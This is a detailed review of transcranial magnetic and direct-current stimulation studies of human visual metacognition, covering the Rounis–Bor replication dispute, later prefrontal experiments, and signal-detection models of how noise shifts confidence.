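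In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal cortex impairs metacognitive visual awareness*, Rounis, Maniscalco and colleagues (2010) applied theta-burst stimulation to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes. Afterwards, participants answered as accurately as before, but their ratings separated correct answers from errors less well. In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) could not replicate the result. The two groups then disagreed about which participants' data belonged in the analysis. Later experiments have found that stimulation made the ratings less able to separate correct answers from errors, had no effect or, at a different site, made them better able to do so.

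### The original experiment

Twenty people looked at a cross while a square and a diamond appeared for 33 milliseconds, one on each side of it. A mask appeared a tenth of a second after the shapes did, which made the shapes hard to see. People used a single key press to report which side the diamond was on and whether the shapes had looked "clear" or "unclear". "Clear" meant clearer than usual in the experiment, and people aimed to use the two labels about equally often. They were rating visibility instead of confidence, but the same analysis applies to both.

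Each person did the task before and after real stimulation (300 pulses over 20 seconds on each side of the head), and before and after a sham version.

Two interleaved staircases held accuracy near 75% by adjusting the contrast of the shapes. Each staircase raised the contrast after an error and lowered it after a run of correct answers, two in a row on one staircase and three on the other. A staircase settles at the accuracy where the required run has a 50% chance, which is 71% for runs of two and 79% for runs of three.

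The program adjusted the shapes' contrast to hold accuracy at 75%, so unchanged accuracy is by itself weak evidence that stimulation left vision intact. If stimulation had damaged vision, people would have needed darker shapes to stay at 75%. Instead, they needed less contrast after both real and sham stimulation, which Rounis and colleagues attributed to practice.

Rounis and colleagues measured metacognitive sensitivity as meta-d′ minus d′, rather than as their ratio. It fell by about 0.4 more after real stimulation than after sham. People also called fewer shapes clear in the second block after both real and sham stimulation, so a general drop in visibility does not explain the larger fall after real stimulation.

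### How a noisier readout lowers sensitivity

A change in mean confidence alone would make Ana's ratings like Ben's. Rounis and colleagues reported a change that would make them more like Cleo's, which are uninformative. In theory, a shift in the confidence criteria would not lower meta-d′.

Noise would. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, model the effect as noise that enters after the choice and before the rating. For the rating, the observer compares the internal evidence x with a confidence criterion k, but a random amount ε, new on every trial, disturbs the comparison. After answering "diamond on the right", the observer reports "clear" if

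x > k + ε

The noise ε comes too late to affect the choice, so d′ and accuracy stay the same. Suppose an observer is right 75% of the time and rates half of all trials as clear. Without ε, the observer rates 58% of correct answers and 26% of errors as clear. If ε varies as much as the sensory noise and the observer still rates half the trials as clear, those ratings go to 54% of correct answers and 37% of errors, and meta-d′ drops from 1.35 to about 0.7. A drop of 0.4 in meta-d′ would take less noise.

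Meta-d′ cannot separate noise in the evidence for confidence from noise in the criterion, so even a firm replication would show only that the prefrontal cortex contributes to some step between the evidence and the confidence rating.

### The attempt to repeat it

Bor and colleagues used software that Rounis and colleagues had given them, but made several changes that they considered improvements. Most importantly, they replaced sham stimulation with real pulses to the vertex, the crown of the head. Prefrontal stimulation can make the face twitch and hurt slightly, and sham stimulation does not, so people in the original experiment could probably tell them apart and might have expected to do worse after real stimulation. Bor and colleagues also replaced the labels "clear" and "unclear" with "random guess" and "at least some confidence", because trying to use the original labels about equally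 often might burden people's memory.

They divided 90 volunteers into five groups and stimulated a different combination of sites in each. Only two groups are directly relevant to the original result: 17 people who received stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, and 18 who received stimulation of the vertex. Everyone did 300 trials before stimulation and 300 after.

Bor and colleagues then excluded anyone whose hit rate or false-alarm rate, for the choice or for the rating, was below 5% or above 95% in either block. Meta-d′ depends on z-scores, which change very fast when a rate is near 0 or 1, so a single key press can distort the score of someone who hardly ever uses one of the labels. If a person makes 37 errors of one kind, rating two of them clear instead of one moves the z-score by 0.32, while rating 16 clear instead of 15 moves it by only 0.07. The researchers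 excluded 27 people under this rule and ten more for problems with accuracy or with the stimulation, which left twelve in each of the two main groups.

Meta-d′ minus d′ changed by 0.06 more in the prefrontal group than in the vertex group, in the direction of better sensitivity (one-sided P = 0.41). Bor and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which here is how many times more likely the data are under an effect like the one Rounis and colleagues found than under no effect. Values below a third conventionally count as substantial evidence for no effect. The prefrontal group's value was 0.46, so the data were only about twice as likely if stimulation did nothing. On this measure, none of the four stimulated groups had a value below a third, so the study found no evidence of an effect but no substantial evidence against one either.

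In a second experiment, 27 new people first had prefrontal stimulation. Those whose sensitivity score changed by more than 0.4 in either direction came back for vertex stimulation, the control. Those whose score then changed by no more than 0.2 came back to repeat the cycle. After exclusions, 17 people remained. Seven had changed by more than 0.4 after prefrontal stimulation, three for the worse and four for the better, and six of the seven also changed after vertex stimulation. Nobody showed the expected pattern of a fall after prefrontal stimulation and no change after vertex stimulation. Combining both experiments gave a Bayes factor of 0.34.

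People in the second experiment varied so much that this search for individual cases had little chance of succeeding. The published changes have a standard deviation of about 0.55, so nearly half of people would cross the 0.4 threshold even if stimulation did nothing. If stimulation lowered scores by 0.4 on average, only about one person in seven would show a fall that large and then stay within 0.2 after the control, and about one in 50 would do so twice.

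The average rose by 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.35. Bor and colleagues put the corresponding change in the original experiment at −0.35, which is outside that interval. The comparison lacks a control, because most people never had the vertex session, but it is better evidence against a large effect than the fact that no individual fitted the pattern.

### The argument over exclusions

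Maniscalco co-wrote both the original paper and the reply. Ruby and colleagues point out that Bor's group found a significant effect when they put the excluded people back in (one-sided P = 0.037). Bor's group had reported this result as a warning about the effects of unstable scores, but Ruby and colleagues read it as a successful replication that disappeared when those people were excluded.

They argue that an exclusion rule is justified only if it reduces false positives or false negatives. They simulated 1,000 experiments like Bor's first one in which stimulation had no effect, and 1,000 in which it had the effect that Rounis and colleagues reported. Among the experiments with no effect, 4.6% gave a false positive without exclusions and 4.8% with them. The simulations therefore give no reason to think that keeping all participants produces spurious effects.

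They then asked how often a result would be significant with everyone included and lose significance after the exclusions. This happened in 8.9% of the simulations with a real effect and 2.9% of those without one. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a real effect is

0.089 / (0.089 + 0.029) ≈ 75%

Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) reply in *Response to Ruby et al* that they excluded people because meta-d′ no longer measures metacognition at such extreme rates, and that this justifies the exclusions regardless of their effect on false positives. When they reanalysed the full sample, a rank-based test, which is less sensitive to outliers, gave P = 0.19, and two other ways of estimating meta-d′ gave P values of about 0.65. They do not consider an effect a replication if it appears with only one estimator and one kind of test.

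Bor's group has the better case on this point. The 75% figure is also flawed. The simulations counted a result as significant only if it passed a two-sided F test, but the full-sample result passed only a one-sided test, and its two-sided P value is about 0.07. The pattern that Ruby and colleagues put into Bayes' rule therefore did not occur. Their simulations also show that exclusions raise the chance of detecting a real effect from 30% to 41%, which makes it less likely that the exclusions hid one.

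Ruby and colleagues are right that the replication was too small. By their estimate, the second experiment had a 31% chance of detecting the original effect, and a plain repeat of the original design with the same 27 people would have had a 57% chance. But they estimate that the original experiment also had a 31% chance. When a study with so little power finds a significant effect, it usually overestimates the effect's size, so the true effect size is probably well below 0.4.

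Applying the exclusion rule to the original data also cannot show whether the original finding was sound, because the rule excludes 13 of the 20 participants. At the request of Bor's group, Ruby and colleagues applied it anyway and found no effect in the remaining seven, but a sample that small was very unlikely to reveal an effect even if there was one.

Two of their other objections were still unresolved in 2018. The first was that visibility and confidence ratings sometimes behave differently, so the effect might exist only for visibility. The second was that vertex stimulation might not be neutral. In the full sample, most of the difference came from a rise of 0.45 in the vertex group, while the prefrontal group fell by 0.29. Bor's group interprets that rise as a sign that the result was spurious.

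### Later tests of the dorsolateral area

Both groups had found the prefrontal site by measuring five centimetres forward from the spot where stimulation makes the hand twitch, a method that can target different areas in different people. Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported*, used each person's MRI scan to guide the coil. They stimulated only the left prefrontal cortex, close to the original experiment's estimated target on that side. For comparison, they also stimulated the foot area of the somatosensory cortex in the same people.

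People saw a face for 17 milliseconds at one of six contrasts, judged whether it was upright or upside down, and rated how clearly they had seen it on a four-point scale. In the 28 people with usable data, prefrontal stimulation lowered the type-2 ROC area at the contrast nearest to 75% accuracy (P = 0.027). Meta-d′ also fell (P = 0.046), but the fall in meta-d′ minus d′ was not significant (P = 0.094). The effect of stimulation on meta-d′ minus d′ varied across the six contrasts (P = 0.005) and was strongest in the middle of the range. Discrimination and average visibility did not change significantly.

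The lower sensitivity came from higher visibility ratings on errors, whereas Rounis and colleagues had reported lower ratings on correct answers. A noisier readout would produce both effects, as in the example above, where correct answers were rated clear less often and errors more often.

But Lapate and colleagues used few trials. Each person saw 24 faces at each contrast after each kind of stimulation, so a person with 75% accuracy made about six errors in each set of 24. Rahnev found measures of metacognition unreliable even with 50 trials. When 32 people judged whether the same kinds of face looked happy or fearful, stimulation had no effect on any measure. The two tasks differed significantly on only one of the three measures, so the experiment does not establish that the area handles orientation but not emotion.

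Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness*, used squares and diamonds again. They preregistered the experiment, used MRI to guide the coil, and tested everyone in three sessions a week apart, stimulating the prefrontal, parietal or somatosensory cortex on both sides. They also used the original "clear" and "unclear" labels, so Ruby's objection about confidence ratings does not apply to their experiment. Of the 33 people who finished, 12 failed the inclusion criteria, most because they were right less than 60% of the time.

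With real shapes, efficiency in the remaining 21 people was slightly higher after prefrontal stimulation than after control stimulation. The data favoured no decrease over a decrease by a Bayes factor of 8, which is the strongest single result against the original effect.

The same people also judged illusory squares and diamonds, whose edges appear when discs with a wedge cut out are placed where the corners would be. Prefrontal stimulation did lower efficiency in this task, after Martin and colleagues removed one outlier (t = 1.89, one-sided P < 0.05). The Bayes factor in favour of a fall was only 2, and a two-sided test would not have been significant. Martin and colleagues suggest that illusory shapes depend more on the brain's expectations, which the prefrontal cortex may help to form. *Endogenous Attention Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, a pilot experiment, offers some support.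 In it, a misleading cue about where to attend lowered efficiency after control stimulation but not after dorsolateral stimulation.

Two features of the 2023 experiment might have hidden an effect in the task with real shapes. Martin and colleagues adjusted the strength of the pulses for the depth of the cortex, so the pulses were about half as strong over the prefrontal site as over the control site. Efficiency was also already low, which left less room for it to fall. But people did the illusory task under the same stimulation and with even lower efficiency, so neither problem can explain why an effect would appear in that task and not with real shapes.

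### A rise at the front of the brain

Stimulation further forward has improved sensitivity. Hobot, Skóra and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Theta Burst Stimulation to the left anterior medial prefrontal cortex*, targeted an area near the midline behind the forehead. After each of three treatments, 21 people completed about 450 trials in which they judged which way faint stripes tilted and rated how clearly they had seen them. The treatments were 40 seconds of continuous bursts, which should dampen the cortex; intermittent bursts, which should excite it; and a sham.

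After continuous theta-burst stimulation, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was 0.11 higher than after sham stimulation (P = 0.039). A second estimation method gave an increase of 0.09 (P = 0.075). A staircase held accuracy at 79%, and the contrast that participants needed did not differ significantly. Participants gave lower visibility ratings when they were wrong, and Hobot and colleagues suggest that participants had become better at noticing errors.

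If dampening the area improves sensitivity, exciting it should reduce it. Intermittent bursts instead raised the ratio by 0.05, which was not significantly different from either the sham or continuous bursts. The experiment also had no active control site, so people could feel the difference between real and sham stimulation, a weakness that Bor's group identified in the original.

Bor's group cites a 2016 experiment in which Rahnev and colleagues also improved sensitivity with theta-burst stimulation, at both an anterior and a dorsolateral site. Lapate and colleagues note that this dorsolateral site was further forward than their own. The border between areas where stimulation has opposite effects might therefore run through the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but nobody has tested this by stimulating both sides of the proposed border in the same people.

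### What remains of the dorsolateral effect

Standardised effect sizes allow a rough comparison of the dorsolateral experiments. Each is the change in meta-d′ − d′ divided by the standard deviation of that change. Negative values mean lower metacognitive sensitivity after prefrontal stimulation than after the control.

| Task and year | Control | People analysed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked shapes, 2010 | Sham | 20 | −0.69 |
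| Masked shapes, 2017 | Vertex | 24 | +0.09 |
| Face orientation, 2020 | Somatosensory cortex | 28 | −0.33 |
| Face emotion, 2020 | Somatosensory cortex | 32 | −0.20 |
| Masked shapes, 2023 | Somatosensory cortex | 21 | +0.22 |
| Illusory shapes, 2023 | Somatosensory cortex | 20 | −0.42 |

The only experiment with a sham control found the largest effect. The effects in the other five average about −0.13. That average is crude, because some results come from the same people and the 2017 experiment compared separate groups, but it suggests any general effect is much smaller than the original one. An experiment would need about 200 people, each tested with both kinds of stimulation, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Bor and colleagues have proposed a large experiment with MRI guidance, a finer rating scale and both sham and active controls, which would be suitable for detecting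 an effect of this size.

The theta-burst experiments therefore do not establish that metacognitive sensitivity depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The area may still make a small contribution, or one limited to ambiguous stimuli such as illusory shapes. The experiments are also poor evidence that the area plays no part, because 20 seconds of weak pulses may barely disturb it, or neighbouring areas may compensate. The effects of stimulation can spread through connected networks, as Hobot (2023) argues in *Neural underpinnings of visual awareness investigated with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, so even a reliable change in ratings would not prove that the tissue under the coil computes them.

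Ruby's group bases its wider case for the prefrontal cortex partly on evidence from brain damage. In a 2014 study by Fleming and colleagues, seven patients with anterior prefrontal damage had about half the usual metacognitive efficiency on a visual task, and no such loss on a memory task. This effect is far larger than any in the table, but the damage was at the front of the prefrontal cortex, where theta-burst stimulation has so far improved metacognitive sensitivity.

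## Prefrontal stimulation that shifts average confidence

Researchers have mostly used theta-burst stimulation to try to change metacognitive sensitivity. It may be less suited to shifting mean confidence, because the pulses end before the task begins and people have time to readjust their ratings. In an experiment published in 2018, Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev avoided this problem by delivering pulses during every decision. Pulses over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lowered people's mean confidence without a detectable change in accuracy. *Distinguishing the Role of Dorsolateral and Anterior PFC in Visual Metacognition* (Shekhar, 2021) describes the experiment in full. Researchers have since used weak currents at two other prefrontal sites, which lowered mean confidence at one and raised it at the other.

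### Pulses during each decision

The 18 people in the analysis saw a faint striped patch for a tenth of a second and judged whether it tilted left or right. They gave their answer and confidence rating with a single key press. The hand they used indicated the direction, and the finger indicated their confidence, from 1 for the index finger to 4 for the little finger.

On each trial, a coil delivered three pulses, 250, 350 and 450 milliseconds after the patch appeared. People responded after about 950 milliseconds. Shekhar and Rahnev chose the starting time because recordings from monkeys suggest that the brain begins to settle on a choice after about 200 milliseconds. In a pilot experiment with separate key presses for the choice and the confidence rating, people gave the rating about 500 milliseconds after the choice. If preparing the movement takes 200 milliseconds, about 300 are left to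 work out how confident to be. The researchers conclude that the prefrontal cortex does a significant part of this work between 250 and 450 milliseconds after the patch appears. But they gave no pulses outside that window, so the experiment cannot show that the timing mattered.

The coil stayed over one of three sites in the right hemisphere for each block of 40 trials: the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior prefrontal cortex 2.6 centimetres further forward, or the somatosensory cortex as a control. Each person completed 240 trials per site over two days. The contrast of the stripes stayed fixed at a level chosen to give about 79% correct without stimulation, so accuracy could fall if the pulses disturbed vision. A staircase would have adjusted the contrast to compensate.

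Dorsolateral pulses lowered the mean rating by 0.09 points on the four-point scale, compared with control pulses (P = 0.005, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). The shift was small but fairly consistent across people, with a mean change about 0.75 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Anterior pulses lowered the mean rating by 0.03 points, which was not significant. But the difference between the two prefrontal sites was not significant either (P = 0.12), so the experiment does not establish that the effect was specific to the dorsolateral area.

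Accuracy did not differ significantly between any two sites. With 240 trials per site, however, a difference of about two percentage points in either direction could go undetected. In a signal-detection model with the settings that Shekhar and Rahnev use, a two-point fall in accuracy would lower the mean confidence rating by about 0.05. An undetected loss of accuracy could therefore explain about half of the drop in confidence, but probably not all of it.

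The researchers had predicted that anterior pulses would change metacognitive efficiency. Averaged over whole blocks, efficiency did not differ between anterior and control stimulation (P = 0.74). They then split each block in half. During anterior stimulation, efficiency was 0.22 higher in the second 20 trials than in the first 20, while during control stimulation it was 0.06 lower (P = 0.028 for the difference between these changes).

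Shekhar and Rahnev interpret this as an improvement that appears only after sustained stimulation, which would fit the higher efficiency that others found after theta-burst stimulation at the front of the brain. But efficiency rose within blocks without rising overall, so anterior pulses could also have lowered it at first and raised it later. This result is also weaker evidence than the change in mean confidence, because the researchers compared the halves of the blocks after finding no overall effect.

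### A two-stage model

Shekhar and Rahnev propose that the dorsolateral area reads out how strong the sensory evidence is and relays this to the anterior area. They suggest that the anterior area then combines it with other influences, such as how confident the person was on earlier trials, to produce the confidence rating.

In their mathematical version, the choice depends only on the sign of the evidence x. The rating depends on

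|x| − Δ + ε

where Δ is the amount of signal lost in the readout and ε is noise at the second stage, counted as positive when it favours the choice. Dorsolateral pulses raise Δ from zero to 0.072 of the standard deviation of the sensory noise. Anterior pulses reduce ε in the second half of each block. Simulations with these settings reproduced both experimental effects, although the researchers chose the settings with the data in view, so this shows only that the mechanism could produce them.

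The anterior part of the model fits less well than the simulations suggest. In the first half of a block, the second-stage noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 at every site. In the second half, it is 0.75 during control stimulation and only 0.10 during anterior stimulation. With those settings, anterior pulses should also raise efficiency over the whole block, but the experiment showed no such rise.

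The dorsolateral part fits the data, but so does a different explanation. In the model, a person gives a rating of 2 or more when

|x| − Δ + ε > 0.45

which is the same condition as

|x| + ε > 0.45 + Δ

Losing a fixed amount of signal, Δ, therefore gives the same ratings as raising every confidence criterion by Δ, except on the roughly 4% of trials with evidence weaker than Δ. In both cases the mean rating falls by about 0.08. Shekhar acknowledges that a shift in criteria would also explain the result, but prefers the loss of signal because magnetic pulses disrupt neural activity, and no known mechanism would make them raise the criteria rather than lower them.

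### Signal, criterion or report

The same ambiguity affects any experiment that shifts mean confidence. A rating can fall because the internal confidence signal is weaker, because the person's criterion is stricter and they need a stronger signal to feel sure, or because their reporting has changed and they give a lower number when they feel just as sure.

Subtracting a constant from every signal, halving every signal and relabelling every "4" as a "3" all keep the trials in the same order from least to most confident. On a fine enough scale, they therefore leave metacognitive sensitivity unchanged, and ratings alone cannot distinguish between them, however many trials an experimenter collects. Adding noise, by contrast, changes the order of the trials and so lowers metacognitive sensitivity.

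The pulses in Shekhar and Rahnev's experiment could have changed people's ratings without changing how sure they felt. Five people found the pulses so uncomfortable that the researchers turned them down. If discomfort made people favour their index fingers, which are easier to control than their little fingers, the layout of the keys meant that their mean rating would fall. Anterior pulses were probably at least as uncomfortable and had a smaller effect, which counts against this explanation. But the difference between the sites was not significant, so the experiment can't rule it out.

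### A weak current near the midline

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current between electrodes on the skin. The current should make neurons near the positive electrode slightly more likely to fire. Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, applied tDCS to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies near the brain's midline. Other researchers' brain scans had shown more activity there when people reported less confidence, so Mattes and Soutschek predicted that exciting the area would make people less confident.

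The 35 participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots, and rated their confidence by moving a cursor along a scale from 1 to 6. A current of 1.5 milliamps entered at the top of the forehead region and left through two electrodes beside it and one under the chin, which drew some of the current deeper. Real and sham stimulation alternated in blocks of 24 trials, with 35-second breaks. In the sham blocks, the current ran only for the first 15 seconds, to produce the usual tingling, and for another 10 seconds a minute later. Each person completed 96 trials with real stimulation and 96 with sham.

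Confidence was lower during real stimulation (P = 0.004). The drop was about half the standard deviation of people's individual changes, and it remained significant after the researchers controlled for accuracy and response time (P = 0.02). The Bayes factor was 2.5, which is weak evidence for an effect.

It is hard to tell how many rating points confidence fell by. The statistical model gives a coefficient of −0.02, which is probably not in points on the six-point scale. If it were, a P value of 0.004 from about 6,600 ratings would require people's ratings to vary by only about a quarter of a point from trial to trial, and ratings on such a scale vary much more than that.

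Accuracy averaged 82%, and stimulation had no significant effect on it (P = 0.44) or on response times (P = 0.33). With this number of trials, the margin of error for accuracy is about two percentage points in each direction, as in the experiment with magnetic pulses.

Mattes and Soutschek conclude that mean confidence and metacognitive sensitivity depend on partly separate mechanisms, because sensitivity and efficiency did not change significantly. The lack of a significant change is weak support for that conclusion. Efficiency rose from 0.44 to 0.53 (P = 0.20), and the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.23, about half the starting value. Their estimate of how much the confidence criteria varied from trial to trial also roughly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.43 (P = 0.053). More variable criteria should lower efficiency, but the efficiency estimate rose. Each person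 made only about 17 errors in each condition, too few to estimate efficiency or criterion variability well.

The cursor started at a random place on every trial, so people could not have produced the result by favouring one finger. They might have moved the cursor less during stimulation, leaving their ratings closer to the random starting points, around the middle of the scale. That would lower the average for anyone who usually gives higher ratings, but it would also make the ratings less informative, and there was no sign of that in the experiment. A weaker signal, stricter criteria and a preference for lower numbers all remain possible explanations.

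The researchers also did not ask whether people could feel the difference between real and sham stimulation. Earlier work suggests that people usually cannot at such low currents, but here the two alternated every few minutes, which makes them easy to compare. Distraction is a less likely explanation, because stimulation also had no significant effect on the same people's accuracy or speed in a task about what a cartoon character falsely believes.

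### A current across the forehead

*Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence* (Saccenti, Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports that stimulation targeting the left orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, raised confidence. The 20 participants each had two sessions at least a week apart, one with a current of 2 milliamps for 20 minutes and one with sham stimulation, in which the current came on only briefly at the beginning and the end. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which session was which, and nobody reported feeling a difference.

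People again judged which of two sets of dots was larger, this time in 240 trials per session, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The smaller set had 6, 20, 50 or 100 dots, and the larger set had one to five more. The researchers did not adjust the difficulty for each person.

Real stimulation raised the mean confidence rating from 5.42 to 5.76 (P = 0.026). These figures do not fit the 0-to-100 scale, but if each unit stands for 10 points, the rise was 3.4 points. Meta-d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.72 (P = 0.048). Saccenti and colleagues did not compare meta-d′ with d′, but people were right about 70% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05. Efficiency (meta-d′ divided by d′) would then have fallen from roughly 0.9 to 0.7.

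Accuracy was 70.2% with real stimulation and 69.2% with sham (P = 0.78). Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anything from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of three. Across the four difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest, accuracy fell by 31 percentage points and the mean confidence rating fell by about two units, or 0.07 units per percentage point. At that rate, the observed one-point difference in accuracy would account for about a fifth of the rise in confidence, and a three-point difference would account for a little more than half.

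The P values are probably too small. Each person had one real session and one sham session, so the experiment provides only 20 comparisons. The analysis allowed people to differ in their average scores but not in their response to stimulation, and it treated the four levels of difficulty as separate evidence about that response. If someone felt more confident on one of the two days, their ratings would probably rise at all four levels, and the analysis would count that one change four times. Each level also had only 60 trials per session, and people made about nine errors on the easiest level, so the estimates of meta-d′ are very noisy. Saccenti and colleagues list low statistical power as a limitation.

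If the fall in sensitivity is real, a uniform change in criteria or reporting cannot explain the whole result, but noise in the confidence signal could. For example, an observer might be right 75% of the time and report high confidence whenever the evidence lies more than one standard deviation from the choice criterion. Noise as large as the sensory noise might then enter after the choice, while the confidence criteria stay fixed.

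| | High ratings on correct answers | High ratings on errors | High ratings overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without added noise | 50% | 19% | 42% |
| With added noise | 52% | 35% | 48% |

The noise leaves accuracy unchanged, raises mean confidence and makes the ratings less informative, as Saccenti and colleagues found. Whether mean confidence rises or falls depends on the observer's criteria. If the observer had already been giving high ratings to most trials, the same noise would have lowered mean confidence. The data would also fit if participants had started choosing ratings less consistently, so this experiment does not rule out a change in reporting.

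All three experiments measured confidence only by asking for a rating. The test with conflicting sights and sounds that Cortese and colleagues proposed for neurofeedback would be just as useful here.

### The wider evidence

In *Neural correlates of metacognition* (Saccenti, Moro and colleagues, 2024), the same group reviewed 25 studies, covering 36 experiments with magnetic stimulation and 16 with electrical stimulation. They found that judgements before a task (such as "I will recognize this word") and judgements after it both depend on the anterior and lateral prefrontal cortex and on areas further back, including the premotor cortex, rather than on separate circuits.

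An area can appear on such a list even if stimulating it has opposite effects in different experiments. Saccenti and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even similar experiments have given contradictory results.

Shekhar and Rahnev lowered confidence with pulses over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Xue and colleagues later gave single pulses over the dorsolateral cortex during a visual task, and confidence rose without a notable change in accuracy. Mattes and Soutschek cite this experiment as one that changed only mean confidence, so added noise is not an obvious explanation for the rise. The rise also weakens Shekhar and Rahnev's case for a loss of signal, which relies on the assumption that disrupting the area should make people less confident. An increase in confidence requires either a stronger signal or a change in criteria or reporting.

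Mattes and Soutschek suggest that the dorsomedial and dorsolateral areas represent how confident a person is, while areas further forward combine this with information about performance. They cite several supporting experiments, but also others in which dorsolateral stimulation changed metacognitive sensitivity. The forehead experiment doesn't fully fit this proposal either, because stimulation near the front of the brain changed both mean confidence and sensitivity.

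The studies might disagree partly because some stimulation disrupts an area and some excites it. If disrupting the front of the prefrontal cortex improves sensitivity, exciting it might reduce sensitivity, as Saccenti and colleagues' result suggests. But Hobot and colleagues found no reduction after theta-burst stimulation meant to excite a nearby area. Researchers could test the idea more directly by reversing the current in the same people. If a current in one direction raises confidence, the opposite current should lower it. Neither of the 2025 experiments included the opposite current.

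Stimulation is also too imprecise to assign these effects to exact areas. Saccenti and colleagues used pads five centimetres wide, with the positive one on the left of the forehead and the negative one on the right. The current may have excited the left side, dampened the right side, or both, and the pads cover the front of the brain as well as the orbitofrontal cortex. Mattes and Soutschek used smaller electrodes, but their target lies deep, so the current has to pass through other tissue to reach it. In their simulation, the field at the target was only 0.09 volts per metre.

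Magnetic pulses are more focused, but Shekhar and Rahnev's coil was 7.5 centimetres across, and their two prefrontal sites were less than three centimetres apart. Their dorsolateral site was also further forward than the one in the dispute between Rounis's and Bor's groups. Shekhar doubts that the experiment can help settle that dispute, because the dorsolateral cortex is large and its parts probably have different functions.

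## Stimulation of visual, parietal and motor areas as a comparison

Researchers have changed people's confidence by stimulating visual, parietal and motor areas as well as the prefrontal cortex, so a change in confidence does not by itself point to a process located in the prefrontal cortex. The visual cortex is an especially useful comparison because it processes the evidence itself. In one experiment, pulses there made people less accurate but more confident.

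### How noise in the visual cortex can raise confidence

In *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy*, Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2012) showed people a small tilted bar for 33 milliseconds and delivered one magnetic pulse a tenth of a second after the bar appeared. People pressed a single key to report both the direction of the tilt (left or right) and their confidence (high or low). The coil was over the visual cortex in half of the blocks and over the vertex, as a control, in the other half.

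Strong pulses over the visual cortex make many people see brief flashes. The researchers put the bar where each person had seen the flashes, then turned the pulses down to 80% of the strength that had produced the flashes. Nobody noticed any effect on how the bar looked.

Eleven people took part, but four never saw flashes and one performed at chance, leaving six. Pulses over the visual cortex lowered d′ in all six, by 0.16 on average (P = 0.006), or about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. But five of the six gave more high ratings than with control pulses, and the sixth gave the same number (P = 0.01). The share of high ratings rose by about five percentage points on average.

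Rahnev and colleagues explain this with only one stream of evidence. They propose that the pulse makes the internal evidence x more variable while people keep their confidence criteria fixed, so the evidence crosses those criteria more often.

Suppose left-tilted bars produce average evidence of −0.75 and right-tilted bars +0.75, with a standard deviation of 1, so that d′ is 1.5. The observer gives a high rating whenever x is more than 0.88 from zero in either direction. For a right-tilted bar,

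P(high rating) = P(x > 0.88) + P(x < −0.88) = 44.8% + 5.2% = 50%

In the researchers' best-fitting model, the pulse raised the standard deviation by about 12%. With that change, the same sum becomes

45.4% + 7.3% = 52.7%

Most of the additional high ratings go to wrong answers, and these ratings are also unjustified. When x is 0.88, the observer is right 79% of the time without the added noise and 74% with it. An observer who knew about the noise would have to move the criterion out to 1.10 to keep the same standard.

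The table compares this with other changes to the evidence, with the criteria fixed throughout. "Signal" means the distance between the two averages.

| Change to the evidence | d′ | Correct answers | High ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 77% | 50% |
| Noise 12% larger | 1.34 | 75% | 53% |
| Signal 11% smaller | 1.34 | 75% | 48% |
| Signal and noise both 12% larger | 1.50 | 77% | 55% |

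More noise and a weaker signal reduce the observer's accuracy by the same amount but move confidence in opposite directions, so the researchers could tell them apart. They compared five models, two of which had separate conscious and unconscious channels, and the noise-only model fitted best. In this example, it predicts that confidence rises by about three points. The observed rise was five, but with six people the true rise could be anywhere from about two points to eight.

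The explanation depends on people not adjusting their criteria, which they could have done because the two kinds of pulse came in separate blocks. However, confidence rose most in the first pair of blocks, before anyone had much chance to compare the two kinds. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, accepts later evidence that people partly allow for differences in noise, but points out that incomplete adjustment still leaves confidence too high.

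A further weakness is that the researchers inferred the added noise from people's answers rather than measuring it. Zylberberg and colleagues (2016) raised this point in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* and tested the idea more directly. They made the motion of a cloud of dots more erratic without changing its average strength or direction, and recorded from motion-sensitive neurons to check that this had the intended effect. According to Rahnev's review, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

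In the neural-network simulation from *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, the effect of noise also depended on which layer it was added to. Random noise in the first layer lowered d′ and raised confidence, while noise in the next-to-last layer lowered meta-d′ more than d′.

Stimulating a visual area does not always raise confidence. In *Effects of cortical microstimulation on confidence in a perceptual decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) passed electric currents through a motion-sensitive area in monkeys. This affected confidence much as a real change in the motion they were watching would, and higher currents lowered both accuracy and confidence.

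The last row of the table matters most for the prefrontal experiments. If an intervention amplifies signal and noise equally, confidence rises but accuracy doesn't change. This looks like evidence for a separate confidence process, even though the intervention only changed processing before the choice. Reducing both equally would lower confidence, as Shekhar and Rahnev's prefrontal pulses did, so those pulses could have produced the same ratings by slightly dampening visual processing through connected areas.

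Rahnev calls the failure to allow for changes in noise "variance neglect" and considers it the most promising explanation for most known dissociations between confidence and accuracy. For prefrontal stimulation, though, Rahnev's review suggests that the area may contribute more to confidence than to the choice.

### A double dissociation between two pathways

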